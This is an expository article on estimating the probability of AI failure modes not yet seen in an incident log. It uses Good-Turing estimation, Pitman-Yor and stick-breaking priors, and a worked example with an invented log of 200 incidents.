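# Estimating the probability of AI failure modes not yet observed, with Pitman-Yor and stick-breaking priors

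## What an incident log can say about failures it does not contain

An incident log lists the occasions on which a system failed and the failure mode, or category of failure, for each. For an AI assistant, deleting files it should have moved is one failure mode and inventing a legal citation is another. Aviation, health care and nuclear power have long relied on such logs, and developers, governments and volunteers have begun to keep them for AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) defines an incident as an event that caused real-world harm or could have caused it, so near misses count too.

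An incident log records past failures, but many of its users care about failures that have not happened yet. Wei and Heim list discovering new risks and pricing insurance among its uses, and note that abilities that emerge in a model after deployment can create unanticipated types of incident. An operator about to widen access to a system, or an insurer about to cover it, therefore has to estimate the probability that the next failure will be of a kind not in the log. Statisticians call this a species-sampling problem. For example, a naturalist who has caught butterflies of 40 species may want to know how likely the next one is to belong to a new species. Statisticians have studied such problems since the 1940s, mostly for biology and language. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies the same reasoning to the deployment of machine-learning systems, describes that connection as much less explored.

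### The example log

In an invented example, a company runs an AI assistant for 10 million sessions and records 200 incidents, which its reviewers sort into 40 failure modes. Twenty of these are singletons, meaning failure modes that have occurred exactly once. The other 20 account for the remaining 180 incidents, an average of nine each. The 10 million sessions are the exposure, the amount of use over which the incidents accumulated. For now, the example assumes that the company records every incident, since unrecorded incidents can distort all the results below.

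The obvious way to estimate probabilities from the example log is to divide each failure mode's count by the total of 200 incidents. A mode with nine incidents gets 9/200, or 4.5%, and a mode with one incident gets 0.5%. The fractions for the 40 logged modes add up to 1, so every other failure mode gets a probability of zero. This would mean that the next incident is certain to be of a kind already in the log.

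The log's own history makes it hard to believe that the probability of a new kind of failure is zero. After the first incident, the reviewers opened a new category 39 more times, and each time the raw frequencies from the day before had put the probability of that event at zero. I. J. Good (1953) warned in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* that the raw frequency is a poor estimate for any category with a small count, and it is worst when the count is zero.

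### Missing mass and the Good-Turing estimator

The missing mass is the probability that the next incident belongs to a failure mode absent from the log. If pⱼ is the true probability that an incident belongs to failure mode j, the missing mass is the sum of pⱼ over all failure modes absent from the log. We cannot compute this sum directly, because we don't know the pⱼ or which failure modes are absent. The missing mass also depends on chance, since two companies running the same assistant would collect different logs, each missing different failure modes.

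There is nevertheless a way to estimate it, which starts from averages over all the logs that might have arisen. Take n incidents that occur independently of one another. Failure mode j is absent if all n incidents belong to other failure modes, which has probability (1 − pⱼ)ⁿ, and when it is absent it adds pⱼ to the missing mass. Hence

expected missing mass after n incidents = Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)ⁿ

where Σ stands for the sum over all failure modes. Now count singletons. Failure mode j is a singleton if one incident belongs to it and the other n − 1 do not. That one incident can stand in any of n places, so

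expected number of singletons after n incidents = n Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)ⁿ⁻¹

Divide the second line by n, and what remains is the expected missing mass after n − 1 incidents. Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2017), in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*, state this identity, which is exact. The only approximation lies in treating n − 1 incidents as if they were n, and with 200 incidents that shifts the expected value by less than 0.2 percentage points, whatever the pⱼ may be. The result is the Good-Turing estimator:

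missing mass ≈ singletons / incidents = 20/200 = 10%

The derivation assumes independence and the same fixed pⱼ throughout, but it does not depend on how many failure modes exist or how their probabilities are distributed.

In *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion*, Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes (2025) derive the same formula with almost no algebra. In their argument, one removes each of the 200 incidents from the log in turn and checks whether the other 199 include its failure mode. They lack it only when the removed incident is the only one of its kind, which happens 20 times. The 10% is thus how often a log of 199 incidents would have lacked the failure mode of the remaining one.

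Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of the missing-mass estimate from n incidents is at most 5/(n − 2) for any set of probabilities, and they cite a sharper bound of 1/n from the statistician Herbert Robbins. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) narrows the worst case to between 0.608/n and 0.618/n. For 200 incidents, that is a root mean squared error of about 5.6 percentage points, so if the estimate is 10%, a true missing mass of 5% or 15% would not be surprising in the worst case.

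An error of a few percentage points matters much more if the true probability is 0.1% than if it is 10%. If no failure mode appears exactly once in the log, the estimate is exactly zero, which repeats the mistake of relying on raw frequencies. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2018) gives a short proof that no estimator can guarantee that the ratio of its estimate to the true value approaches 1 as the data grow, unless one assumes something about how quickly the probabilities of rare categories decrease.

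Alan Turing developed the formula in 1940 or 1941 at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, to estimate the probabilities of three-letter groups that German naval operators picked from a book. There were 17,576 possible groups and he had only a modest sample, so each group was like a rare species. Good, Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, published the formula twelve years later, using animal species as the example. *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* (Zabell, 2023) describes how carefully he hid its origin. Meanwhile, ecologists had come to a related question. The naturalist Alexander Corbet had trapped butterflies in Malaya for two years, catching 118 species once and 74 twice according to *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015). He asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring.

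### Share, count and rate

Corbet wanted a number of species, whereas Turing's formula gives a probability. People who ask about "new failures" in an AI system can mean either, and they can also mean how often such failures will trouble the people who use it. It helps to keep three questions apart:

- What share of incidents will be of a kind not yet in the log?
- How many new failure modes will appear?
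- How often will a novel failure occur per session?

The missing mass is the share of future incidents expected to belong to failure modes absent from the present log. For the example log it is about 10%, so roughly 20 of the next 200 incidents should belong to such modes.

The number of new failure modes can be smaller than the number of incidents of unlogged kinds, because several incidents may share the same new failure mode. Suppose the missing 10% consists of 100 failure modes with a probability of 0.1% each. The next 2,000 incidents would then include about 200 of unlogged kinds, which would reveal about 86 new failure modes. If the same 10% instead consisted of 10,000 failure modes with a probability of 0.001% each, the expected 200 incidents would reveal about 198 new failure modes.

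The two quantities are equal only when we look one incident ahead. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) places the missing mass at one end of a scale, where a naturalist's return trip yields a single specimen, and the total number of species at the other, where the trip never ends. Eriksson illustrates the difference by comparing the number of bugs in a program with the number people will run into over a given period. For the 10,000 rare failure modes above, the second number is far smaller than the first, and most of them might never occur in the product's lifetime.

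For a modest look ahead there is a formula for the count as well, which Good published with G. H. Toulmin in 1956. If the log grows by a fraction t of its present size, the expected number of new failure modes is about

tK₁ − t²K₂ + t³K₃ − …

where K₁ is the number of singletons, K₂ the number of failure modes with exactly two incidents, and so on. For 20 more incidents t is 0.1. The first term gives 2 new failure modes, and the later terms can lower that by no more than 0.2. Once t exceeds 1 the powers of t grow instead of shrinking, and a chance difference of one or two in the counts can swing the answer wildly. Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that predictions over a long stretch need some further structure, of the kind a Bayesian model can supply, and that the choice of model will matter more there than it does one step ahead.

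One such structure is a power law, under which the probability of a failure mode falls as a fixed power of its rank from most common to rarest. Ben-Hamou and colleagues show that the ratio of singletons to logged failure modes then estimates how heavy the tail of rare failure modes is. The ratio for the example log is 20/40, or 0.5, and their formula for a doubled log predicts about 17 new failure modes in the next 200 incidents. These would account for about 20 of the incidents, and most would appear only once.

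Estimating the rate requires knowing how much people used the system, but estimating the share or the count does not. A log with 200 incidents and 20 singletons has a missing mass of 10%, however many sessions it covers. The novel-failure rate is the missing mass multiplied by the number of incidents per session. If the incidents came from 10 million sessions, there were 20 incidents per million sessions, and the novel-failure rate is 2 per million. If they came from 20,000 sessions, there was one incident per hundred sessions, and the novel-failure rate is 1 per thousand. These two cases can't be distinguished using a log that records only failures.

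Confusing the share with the rate can reverse a judgement about safety. Suppose the company fixes the assistant's most common failure modes, which had produced 100 of the 200 incidents. Without them the log would hold 100 incidents and the same 20 singletons, so the missing mass would double to 20%. This increase would come from having fewer familiar failures, and the assistant would be no more prone to novel ones.

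### Prior, posterior and exchangeability

Ayed and colleagues' result means that a statistician who wants more than the Good-Turing estimator must assume something about rare failure modes. Bayesian statistics makes such an assumption explicit in a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown quantities that is chosen before looking at the data. Statisticians then use the data to update the prior to a posterior. They multiply the prior probability of each possibility by the probability of the data if that possibility were true, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

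A reviewer at the company might worry about a failure that is absent from the log, such as a leak of one customer's data to another. Before opening the log, she thinks it equally likely that leaks make up 1% or 0.1% of all incidents. The probability of seeing no leaks in 200 incidents is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13, if the true rate is 1%, and 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 0.82, if it is 0.1%. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probabilities are 14% for the 1% rate and 86% for the 0.1% rate. Her probability that the next incident is a leak therefore falls from 0.55% to about 0.23%.

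Like the Good-Turing estimator, this calculation does not use the order in which the incidents happened. This assumes exchangeability: any reordering of the same 200 incidents was as probable as the order that occurred. Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence with known probabilities. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems* (Balocchi, Favaro and Naulet, 2022) starts from a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, which shows that an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if the pⱼ had first been picked at random and every incident had then been drawn independently from them. The prior describes how the pⱼ are picked.

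The estimator assumes that incidents are exchangeable, which may be false. It returns 10% wherever in the log the 20 singletons fell, but if they all fell among the latest 50 incidents, most people would put the chance that the next incident is of a new kind above 10%. Incidents can also come in bursts, as when a faulty software update sets off a dozen in an afternoon. Eriksson remarks that butterflies of one species tend to turn up together, so it is more plausible to treat days as independent than specimens. The company could likewise treat each day's incidents as one observation.

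The reviewer could name the failure she feared, which the company generally cannot do. It is harder to write down a prior for failures that nobody has thought of. One old approach, which Good traces to Harold Jeffreys, fixes a list of s possible failure modes and treats every combination of their probabilities as equally likely at the outset. A failure mode with r incidents out of n then gets probability (r + 1)/(n + s), which is above zero even when r is zero. For the example log, the missing mass is 4% with a list of 50 possible failure modes, 20% with 100, and 80% with 1,000. The estimate depends heavily on the length of the list, and Good set the method aside partly because nobody knows that length.

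Zabell (1991) argues in *Predicting the Unpredictable* that when nobody can list the possible outcomes in advance, exchangeability should apply to how the observations fall into groups, regardless of the groups' names. For the example log, the relevant data are then the sizes of the 40 groups, 20 of which contain a single incident. The Pitman-Yor process, a prior over infinitely many category probabilities, uses such group sizes and does not require a list of possible outcomes.

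## How stick-breaking priors reserve probability for unseen categories

The Pitman-Yor process assigns a probability to each of infinitely many failure modes, and the probabilities must add up to 1. Stick-breaking assigns them one at a time. A stick of length 1 represents the total probability. The first failure mode gets a random fraction of the stick, and the length of that piece is its probability. The second gets a random fraction of what remains, and so on forever.

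Suppose the first three fractions are 30%, 20% and 50%. The first failure mode gets 0.30 and leaves 0.70 of the stick. The second gets 20% of 0.70, which is 0.14, and leaves 0.56. The third gets 50% of 0.56, which is 0.28. Later pieces tend to be shorter, but the third piece here is twice as long as the second.

If Vᵢ is the fraction that the i-th break removes, the probability of failure mode i is

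Pᵢ = Vᵢ (1 − V₁)(1 − V₂) … (1 − Vᵢ₋₁)

Different distributions for the Vᵢ produce different priors. For the Pitman-Yor process, Balocchi and colleagues draw each Vᵢ independently from Beta(1 − α, θ + iα), where the discount α is at least 0 and less than 1, and the concentration θ is greater than −α. Beta(a, b) is a distribution over the numbers between 0 and 1 with mean a/(a + b), and Beta(1, 1) makes all those numbers equally likely.

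Each Vᵢ is certain to be less than 1, so every break leaves part of the stick, and after any finite number of breaks there is still some probability for later failure modes. The remainder shrinks towards zero as the breaks continue, so the infinitely many pieces together make up the whole stick.

### How much of the stick remains

Because the breaks are independent, the expected remainder is the product of the expected fractions that each break leaves. From the mean of the Beta distribution, the i-th break leaves on average

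(θ + iα) / (θ + 1 + (i − 1)α)

of the stick it starts with. For the Dirichlet process α is 0, and with θ = 1 this fraction is 1/2 at every break. After 10 breaks the expected remainder is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1024, which is about 0.1%. For the Pitman-Yor process with α = 0.5 and the same θ, the fraction is (i + 2)/(i + 3), and the product is

3/4 × 4/5 × 5/6 × … × 12/13 = 3/13

or about 23%. Every numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it.

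The two results differ so much because every break in the Dirichlet process removes the same average fraction of the remaining stick, while with α = 0.5 that fraction shrinks. The first break removes a quarter on average, the second a fifth, the third a sixth, and the tenth a thirteenth. After 100 breaks the expected remainder is 3/103, or 2.9%, compared with less than 10⁻³⁰ for the Dirichlet process.

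The same arithmetic gives the expected length of each piece. In the Dirichlet process with θ = 1, the expected lengths halve each time, forming a geometric tail, and the 20th failure mode has an expected probability of about one in a million. With α = 0.5 and the same θ, the expected length of the i-th piece is 3/((i + 2)(i + 3)), or roughly 3/i² when i is large, and the 20th failure mode still gets about 0.6%. For any positive α, the tail follows a power law. Balocchi and colleagues give the exponent as −1/α, so far down the ranking, a failure mode's probability is roughly proportional to its rank raised to that power. The failure mode ranked 2,000th is about a hundredth as probable as the one ranked 200th if α is 0.5, and about an eighteenth as probable if α is 0.8.

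### The same prior as an urn

A company that reviews incidents one at a time observes a sequence in which each incident either repeats a known failure mode or starts a new one, not the stick itself. Stick-breaking has an equivalent rule for such sequences. Zabell traces this rule to the English mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who in 1838 proposed adding a category for unobserved species to those already known. Zabell shows that an urn with one black ball and some coloured ones reproduces De Morgan's probabilities. Drawing a coloured ball means seeing a known species again, and the ball goes back with another of the same colour. Drawing the black ball means finding a new species, and it goes back with a ball of a new colour.

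The Pitman-Yor process needs only a small change to this urn. The black ball starts with weight θ, and the chance of drawing any ball is proportional to its weight. Each time someone draws the black ball, its weight rises by α and the ball of the new colour enters with weight 1 − α. A repeat of an old colour adds a ball of weight 1. After n draws that have produced k colours, the black ball weighs θ + kα, a colour drawn nᵢ times weighs nᵢ − α, and everything together weighs θ + n. For an incident log this means

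chance that the next incident is of a new failure mode = (θ + kα) / (θ + n)

chance that it is of logged failure mode i = (nᵢ − α) / (θ + n)

*Exchangeable and partially exchangeable random partitions* (Pitman, 1995) gives this two-parameter rule and relates it to the Chinese restaurant process, which Pitman and Lester Dubins had devised for α = 0. In this process, customers, who represent incidents, enter a restaurant with an unlimited number of tables, which represent failure modes. Each customer either joins an occupied table, with a probability that grows with the number of people sitting there, or starts a new one.

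With α = 0.5 and θ = 1 again, the first incident is always new, and the second has a 75% chance of being new and a 25% chance of repeating the first. The probability that the second repeats the first and the third is new is 0.25 × 0.5, or 1/8. The probability that the second is new and the third repeats the first is 0.75 × 0.5/3, which is also 1/8. The probabilities at each step depend on the earlier incidents, but the order of the incidents does not affect the probability of the whole log, as exchangeability requires.

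The parameter α is called the discount because the formulas subtract α from the incident count of each logged failure mode and assign the total to failure modes that nobody has seen. The subtraction is proportionally largest for rare modes. With α = 0.5, a mode with nine incidents is 17 times as likely to come next as a mode with one (8.5 against 0.5), although its raw count is only nine times as large.

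The parameters of the Beta distribution in the stick-breaking recipe follow from the urn. Once the first colour has appeared, it weighs 1 − α and the black ball weighs θ + α. From then on, every draw adds a weight of 1 either to the first colour or to everything else. In an urn with two such sides and starting weights a and b, the first side's long-run share of the draws has a Beta(a, b) distribution. The first colour's share therefore follows Beta(1 − α, θ + α), the same distribution as V₁. If we ignore the draws of the first colour, the same argument shows that the second colour's share of the remaining draws follows Beta(1 − α, θ + 2α), and so on for each later colour. Pitman proves that the urn and stick-breaking constructions are equivalent for every permitted α and θ.

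He also covers negative values of α, for which the black ball gets lighter each time someone draws it. If α = −1 and θ is a whole number s, the ball's weight reaches zero after s colours, and no further failure modes can appear. This gives the rule for a fixed list of s possible failure modes that Good set aside.

### How fast new failure modes appear

The expected number of failure modes in a log is the sum of the chances that each incident reveals a new one. For the Dirichlet process with θ = 1, these chances are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, because k drops out of the formula when α is 0. Their sum over 200 incidents is 5.9 and grows like the logarithm of n. When α is positive, each new failure mode makes further ones more likely. In a long log, the chance of novelty is close to αk/n, so k grows by about α percent whenever n grows by 1 percent, which means that k grows like nᵅ.

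A larger θ or a larger α produces more failure modes, but the table shows that their effects differ. The middle column uses a Dirichlet process with θ = 15, which yields about as many failure modes in 200 incidents as the example log contains.

| | Dirichlet, θ = 1 | Dirichlet, θ = 15 | Pitman-Yor, α = 0.5, θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected remainder after 10 breaks | 0.1% | 52% | 23% |
| Expected remainder after 100 breaks | below 10⁻³⁰ | 0.16% | 2.9% |
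| Expected failure modes in 200 incidents | 5.9 | 40 | 30 |
| Expected failure modes in 2,000 incidents | 8.2 | 74 | 99 |
| Expected failure modes in 20,000 incidents | 10.5 | 108 | 317 |

Under a Dirichlet process, making the incident log ten times longer adds roughly 2.3θ failure modes, whatever the log's starting length. Under a Pitman-Yor process with discount α = 0.5, it multiplies the number of failure modes by about 3.2. The concentration θ matters most while the log is short, and α determines how the number grows in the long run. The difference between the two growth patterns may be hard to see in the first few hundred incidents.

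The proportion of singletons, failure modes with only one incident, also differs between the two processes. Balocchi and colleagues report that under the Pitman-Yor process, the ratio of singletons to logged failure modes approaches α as the log grows, so the example log's ratio of 0.5 fits α = 0.5 well. With that α, an eighth of the failure modes in a long log should have exactly two incidents. Under the Dirichlet process, the number of singletons settles around θ as the log grows, so they make up a shrinking proportion of the logged failure modes.

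The name and notation of the Pitman-Yor process vary between papers. Many call it the two-parameter Poisson-Dirichlet process, and *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) uses θ for the discount, so θ = 0 gives the Dirichlet process.

### The remainder and the missing mass

With α = 0.5 and θ = 1, the expected length of stick left after 40 breaks is 3/43, or about 7%. Pitman shows that if we number the failure modes in the order they first appear, the missing mass after k of them is exactly the length of stick left after k breaks. This gives some basis for taking 7% as the missing mass for a log with 40 failure modes.

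The 7% is an average under the prior, so it is the same however many incidents it took to observe 40 failure modes. The chance that the next incident is a new failure mode does depend on that number. Under the urn rule, it is 21/46, or 46%, after 45 incidents and 21/2001, or about 1%, after 2,000. Estimating the missing mass therefore requires the posterior, which combines the prior with the counts in the log.

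Each piece of the stick also needs a label, which Balocchi and colleagues draw from a base distribution independently of the piece's length. The base distribution must give every individual label a probability of zero so that two pieces never share one. Random decimals between 0 and 1 meet this requirement. The prior may reserve probability for failure modes labelled 0.3716… and 0.8202…, but these labels don't indicate whether the failures are misspelt names or leaked medical records. The company supplies the real description after the incident. Since lengths and labels are independent, the model also can't estimate how harmful the unseen failures might be. With a missing mass of 10%, novel failures could do 1% of the future damage or 90%.

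Zabell presents a theorem by the mathematician J. F. C. Kingman that any category in an infinite exchangeable sequence appears either once or infinitely often. The Pitman-Yor process allows only the second case, because pieces of positive length make up the entire stick. It therefore assumes that all 20 singletons in the example log would recur if the log went on long enough. This assumption does not hold for a failure whose cause can arise only once, such as a fault triggered by one particular date.

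### Zabell's characterisation

The urn could be just one arbitrary rule among many that set something aside for novelty. A theorem that Zabell published in 1997 singles it out. Bacallado, Battiston and colleagues (2017), in *Sufficientness postulates for Gibbs-type priors and hierarchical generalizations*, set out its conditions. In addition to exchangeability, they are:

- Before the data arrive, every way of sorting the incidents into groups has a positive probability.
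- The chance that the next incident is of a new failure mode depends only on the number of incidents n and the number of logged failure modes k.
- The chance that it is of a particular logged failure mode depends only on n and on that mode's own count.

The Pitman-Yor rule therefore holds, for some α and θ, whenever the log contains at least two failure modes. A log with only one is an exception, because the conditions allow for the possibility that no other failure mode exists.

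The conditions are so restrictive that the chance of a logged mode must rise linearly with its count m, in the form cₙ(m − αₙ). This follows from comparing two logs with the same n and k that differ only in one incident, which belongs to failure mode A in the first log and to B in the second. By the second condition, the chance of novelty is the same in both, so the chances of all the logged modes must have the same total. The extra incident must therefore add as much to A's chance as it would to B's, however many incidents each already had.

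Exchangeability requires an incident of A followed by one of B to be as probable as the reverse, which is possible for all counts only if αₙ is the same number α for every n. It also requires an incident of A followed by a new failure mode to be as probable as a new failure mode followed by A. This implies that 1/cₙ increases by exactly 1 with each incident, so it equals θ + n for some constant θ. The next incident therefore repeats a mode logged m times with probability (m − α)/(θ + n), and the remaining probability, (θ + kα)/(θ + n), is the chance of a new mode.

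A reviewer who accepts the conditions therefore has a good reason to use the Pitman-Yor rule, since any other rule would contradict them. She still has to choose α and θ, which the theorem does not determine. The theorem is also about consistent beliefs, and it provides no evidence that a real system's failures behave this way.

A sceptic can reject the third condition. An assistant that has failed in 40 different ways may seem less likely to repeat any one of them than an assistant that has failed in only two, even if that failure mode has the same count in both logs. Bacallado and colleagues prove that if the chance of a repeat may also depend on k, a much larger family of priors qualifies, called Gibbs-type priors. These priors still weight each logged mode by its count minus α, but they allow many other formulas for the chance of a new mode. The main reason to choose the Pitman-Yor process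 from this family is then that its formulas are unusually simple.

When α is 0, population genetics provides a mechanism for the rule, in which the black ball represents mutation and θ is the mutation rate. Bacallado and colleagues find no comparable genetic interpretation of α in the literature. Without a causal account of why failures should follow the rule, the case for a positive α depends on how well it fits data with many rare categories.

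All of these rules also assign each incident to exactly one failure mode, but an assistant that invents a legal citation and then emails it to the wrong client has failed in two ways. Feature-sampling models allow one observation to have several features, and *On Johnson's "sufficientness" postulates for features-sampling models* (2021) looks for similar characterisations of these models. *Extended feature allocation models* (2025) identifies the priors for which predictions about new features depend only on the sample size, or only on the sample size and the number of features seen so far.

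The second condition is the hardest to accept for anyone who finds the Good-Turing estimator convincing, because it makes the number of singletons irrelevant. A log in which each of 40 failure modes occurred exactly five times has the same totals as the example log, 200 incidents and 40 failure modes, so for any fixed α and θ the Pitman-Yor rule gives both logs the same probability that the next incident is a new failure mode. The Good-Turing estimate of that probability is 10% for the example log and zero for the log with no singletons, which most people would agree looks much closer to complete.

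Zabell raises an objection of this kind against an earlier postulate by the philosopher W. E. Johnson, who considered a fixed list of categories. For example, a die might be biased towards one unknown face, with the other five equally likely. If face A comes up 20 times in 100 throws and each of the other faces comes up 16 times, A is probably the favoured face, and its probability is about 20%. If another face comes up 40 times instead, that face is the favoured one, and the best estimate for A is the average of the five remaining faces, including A, which is about 12%. The estimate for A therefore depends on the pattern of the other counts as well as on A's own count. Zabell credits Turing with first noticing that such patterns are informative.

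The singletons can inform the choice of α in the Pitman-Yor process. A log without singletons suggests a small α, which lowers the chance of a new category. This is a reasonable way to use the model, but it gives up part of the justification, because averaging over several possible values of α makes the chance of a new category depend on the whole pattern of counts, which violates Zabell's second condition.

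## From a log to a rate of novel failures

Once α and θ have values, the urn rule turns a log into an estimate of the missing mass. The example log has n = 200 incidents in k = 40 failure modes. With α = 0.5 and θ = 1, the chance that the next incident is of a new failure mode is

(θ + αk) / (θ + n) = 21/201 ≈ 10.4%

The same urn shows how uncertain this figure is. After 200 incidents the black ball weighs 21, and the coloured balls weigh 180 between them. Divide the urn into two sides, with the 40 logged colours on one side and the black ball on the other, together with every colour it will introduce later. Each draw adds a weight of 1 to its own side, so by the same argument that gave the stick-breaking fractions, the unlogged side's long-run share of the draws follows a Beta distribution whose parameters are the present weights:

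missing mass, given the log: Beta(θ + αk, n − αk)

Arbel, Favaro and colleagues (2015) derive this posterior in *Bayesian nonparametric inference for discovery probabilities* and use it to put intervals around the estimate. For the example log, the posterior is Beta(21, 180), which has a mean of 10.4%. If the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the missing mass is between 6.6% and 15.0%.

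The posterior's standard deviation is about 2.2 percentage points, well below the Good-Turing estimator's worst-case error of 5.6 points. The extra precision comes from the model. On a simulated sample of 1,000 observations from a power law, Arbel and colleagues found that both methods estimated the missing mass at about 59%, close to the true 60%. The Good-Turing interval ran from 44% to 74% and the Pitman-Yor interval from 56% to 62%. Across their five simulated samples, the Good-Turing intervals always contained the true value, while the Pitman-Yor intervals contained it four times and missed once by less than half a percentage point. Five samples are too few to judge a method, but the Pitman-Yor intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, because they are computed as if the best-fitting values of α and θ were known exactly.

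### How the singletons return

With α and θ fixed, this posterior depends only on n and k, so a log with five incidents in each of 40 failure modes gives the same 10.4% as the example log.

The individual counts matter again if the company estimates α from the log. The usual way is to choose the values of α and θ under which the log would have been most probable. The urn gives that probability as a product with one factor per incident. Apart from denominators that do not involve α, the factors are:

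- θ + αj for an incident that starts a new failure mode when j are already in the log;
- m − α for an incident that repeats a failure mode already logged m times.

Raising α increases the factors for new failure modes and reduces those for repeats. The factor for a first repeat, 1 − α, falls by the largest proportion. A singleton contributes a factor for its first appearance but none for repeats, so it raises the best-fitting α.

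If the 20 non-singleton failure modes in the example log have nine incidents each and θ stays at 1, the best-fitting α is about 0.44 and the estimated missing mass is 9.2%. With the same θ, the log with five incidents in every failure mode has a best-fitting α of about 0.29 and an estimate of 6.3%. The estimate falls, as it should, but far less than the Good-Turing estimate, which drops from 10% to zero. Fitting θ as well does not help, because the best fit for the second log is then α = 0 and a θ of about 15, which gives 6.9%.

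The model's estimate cannot go much lower because every Pitman-Yor prior with α of zero or more assumes infinitely many failure modes. The model can assign the remaining modes a low probability, but no log can bring that probability to zero. A company with reason to think its 40 categories are complete should use a prior that allows a finite number of failure modes.

### A smoothed Good-Turing estimate

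In a long log with a positive α, θ is small beside αk and n, so the estimate is close to αk/n. The process also predicts roughly αk singletons for such a log, so the Bayesian estimate is close to the Good-Turing estimate computed with the predicted number of singletons instead of the observed number. *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics* (Favaro, Nipoti and Teh, 2014) proved this for large samples, and Arbel and colleagues extended it to all Gibbs-type priors. *Exact Good-Turing characterization of the two-parameter Poisson-Dirichlet superpopulation model* (Cerquetti, 2019) showed that for a Pitman-Yor population the Bayesian estimate matches the exact form of Good-Turing estimation at any sample size.

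In the example log, the predicted and observed numbers of singletons are both 20, so the two estimates, 10.4% and 10%, differ only because of θ.

Good had already recommended smoothing the counts, because the raw counts are erratic. The problem is worst for failure modes already in the log. To estimate the total probability of the failure modes seen r times, his method uses the number seen r + 1 times. In one of Arbel and colleagues' simulated samples, no species had exactly six observations, so the unsmoothed estimate for the species with five was zero. The true total probability of those species was 2.2%, and the Pitman-Yor estimate was 1.6%. Smoothing also removes real departures from the predicted pattern, such as a log with no failure modes seen exactly once.

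### New failure modes in the next thousand incidents

The black ball also predicts how many new failure modes a longer log will contain. Call its present weight W, which is θ + αk. The next draw picks it with probability W/(θ + n) and then adds α to it, so its expected weight after one draw is W × (1 + α/(θ + n)). The total weight of the urn rises by exactly 1 at each draw, so the following draw multiplies the expected weight by 1 + α/(θ + n + 1), and so on. Each new failure mode adds α to the black ball. Dividing the expected gain in weight by α therefore gives the expected number of new failure modes in the next m incidents:

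expected new failure modes = (k + θ/α) × (R − 1)

R is the product of the m multipliers and is close to ((θ + n + m)/(θ + n)) raised to the power α. Balocchi and colleagues give an equivalent formula. With m = 1, the forecast is 21/201, the chance that the next incident shows a new failure mode. With m = 1,000, R is about 2.446, and the forecast is 42 × 1.446, or about 61 new failure modes.

The table extends the forecast and converts incidents into sessions at the log's rate of 20 incidents per million.

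| Further incidents | Further sessions | Expected new failure modes | Chance that the incident after these is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 million | 17 | 7.4% |
| 1,000 | 50 million | 61 | 4.3% |
| 10,000 | 500 million | 257 | 1.5% |

The 17 new failure modes in the first row agree with the power-law formula of Ben-Hamou and colleagues. In the second row, about 104 of the 1,000 incidents should belong to failure modes absent from the present log, an average of fewer than two incidents for each of the 61 new modes.

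Simulating the urn on a computer gives the range around a forecast. *Gaussian credible intervals in Bayesian nonparametric estimation of the unseen* (Contardi, Dolera and Favaro, 2025) describes the procedure. The program starts with 200 incidents and 40 failure modes and draws at random, with the urn's probability, whether the next incident shows a new failure mode. It then updates both totals and repeats until it has added m incidents. Many such runs give the distribution of the number of new failure modes. The paper also derives a normal approximation that avoids the simulation. For 1,000 further incidents, the approximation gives a 95% interval of about 38 to 84, again taking α and θ as known.

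### Novel failures per million sessions

An operator who wants to know how often novel failures will occur also needs the incident rate. Suppose that incidents occur independently and at a constant rate λ per million sessions. The number of incidents in T million sessions then follows a Poisson distribution with mean λT. The Gamma distribution is a convenient prior for λ. It covers the positive numbers and has shape a, rate b and mean a/b. After N incidents in T million sessions, the posterior is Gamma(a + N, b + T). The prior therefore counts for as much as b million earlier sessions in which the number of incidents was a.

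A common weak prior is a = 1/2 with b close to zero. For the example log, the posterior is then Gamma(200.5, 10), with a mean of about 20 incidents per million sessions and a 95% interval of 17.4 to 22.9. This is the rate of recorded incidents, so the true rate is higher if some go unrecorded.

The novel-failure rate is λ times the missing mass. Multiplying their posterior means requires the two quantities to be independent given the log, which they are under this model if their priors are independent. The probability of the log is the product of two factors. The first is the probability of getting 200 incidents in 10 million sessions, which depends on λ but not on the probabilities of the failure modes. The second is the probability that those 200 incidents fall into these 40 groups, which depends on the failure-mode probabilities but not on λ. The number of incidents, n, appears in both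 factors, but it is known once the log is complete, so learning λ would reveal nothing more about how the incidents divide into failure modes.

The expected novel-failure rate is therefore

20.05 × 21/201 ≈ 2.1 per million sessions

with a 95% interval of about 1.3 to 3.1. Most of the uncertainty comes from the missing mass, whose standard deviation is 21% of its mean, compared with 7% for the incident rate. Over the next million sessions, the chance of at least one failure of a kind not in the present log is about 86%.

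The independence of the priors is a substantive assumption. If a system that fails often is also likely to fail in many different ways, then a high incident rate is a reason to expect a larger missing mass, and the simple multiplication is no longer correct.

### A log with no incidents

A newly launched assistant may run for a long time without any recorded failure. Its first incident will be a new failure mode by definition, so the novel-failure rate equals the incident rate, and the Pitman-Yor process adds nothing. The company's only evidence is the number of sessions the system has run without an incident.

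The rule of three turns a log with no failures into an upper limit on the failure rate. If each session fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in n sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (Painsky, 2022) sets this equal to 5% and solves for p, which gives approximately ln(20)/n, or about 3/n. If p were any larger, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. Ten million sessions without an incident therefore give a 95% upper limit of 0.3 incidents per million sessions.

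According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require the same rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial. Companies also use it to assign a frequency to side effects found only after a drug goes on sale, which can make an effect look more common than it is. The rule gives the largest plausible rate given the data, so even a drug or an assistant that never fails would get the same limit.

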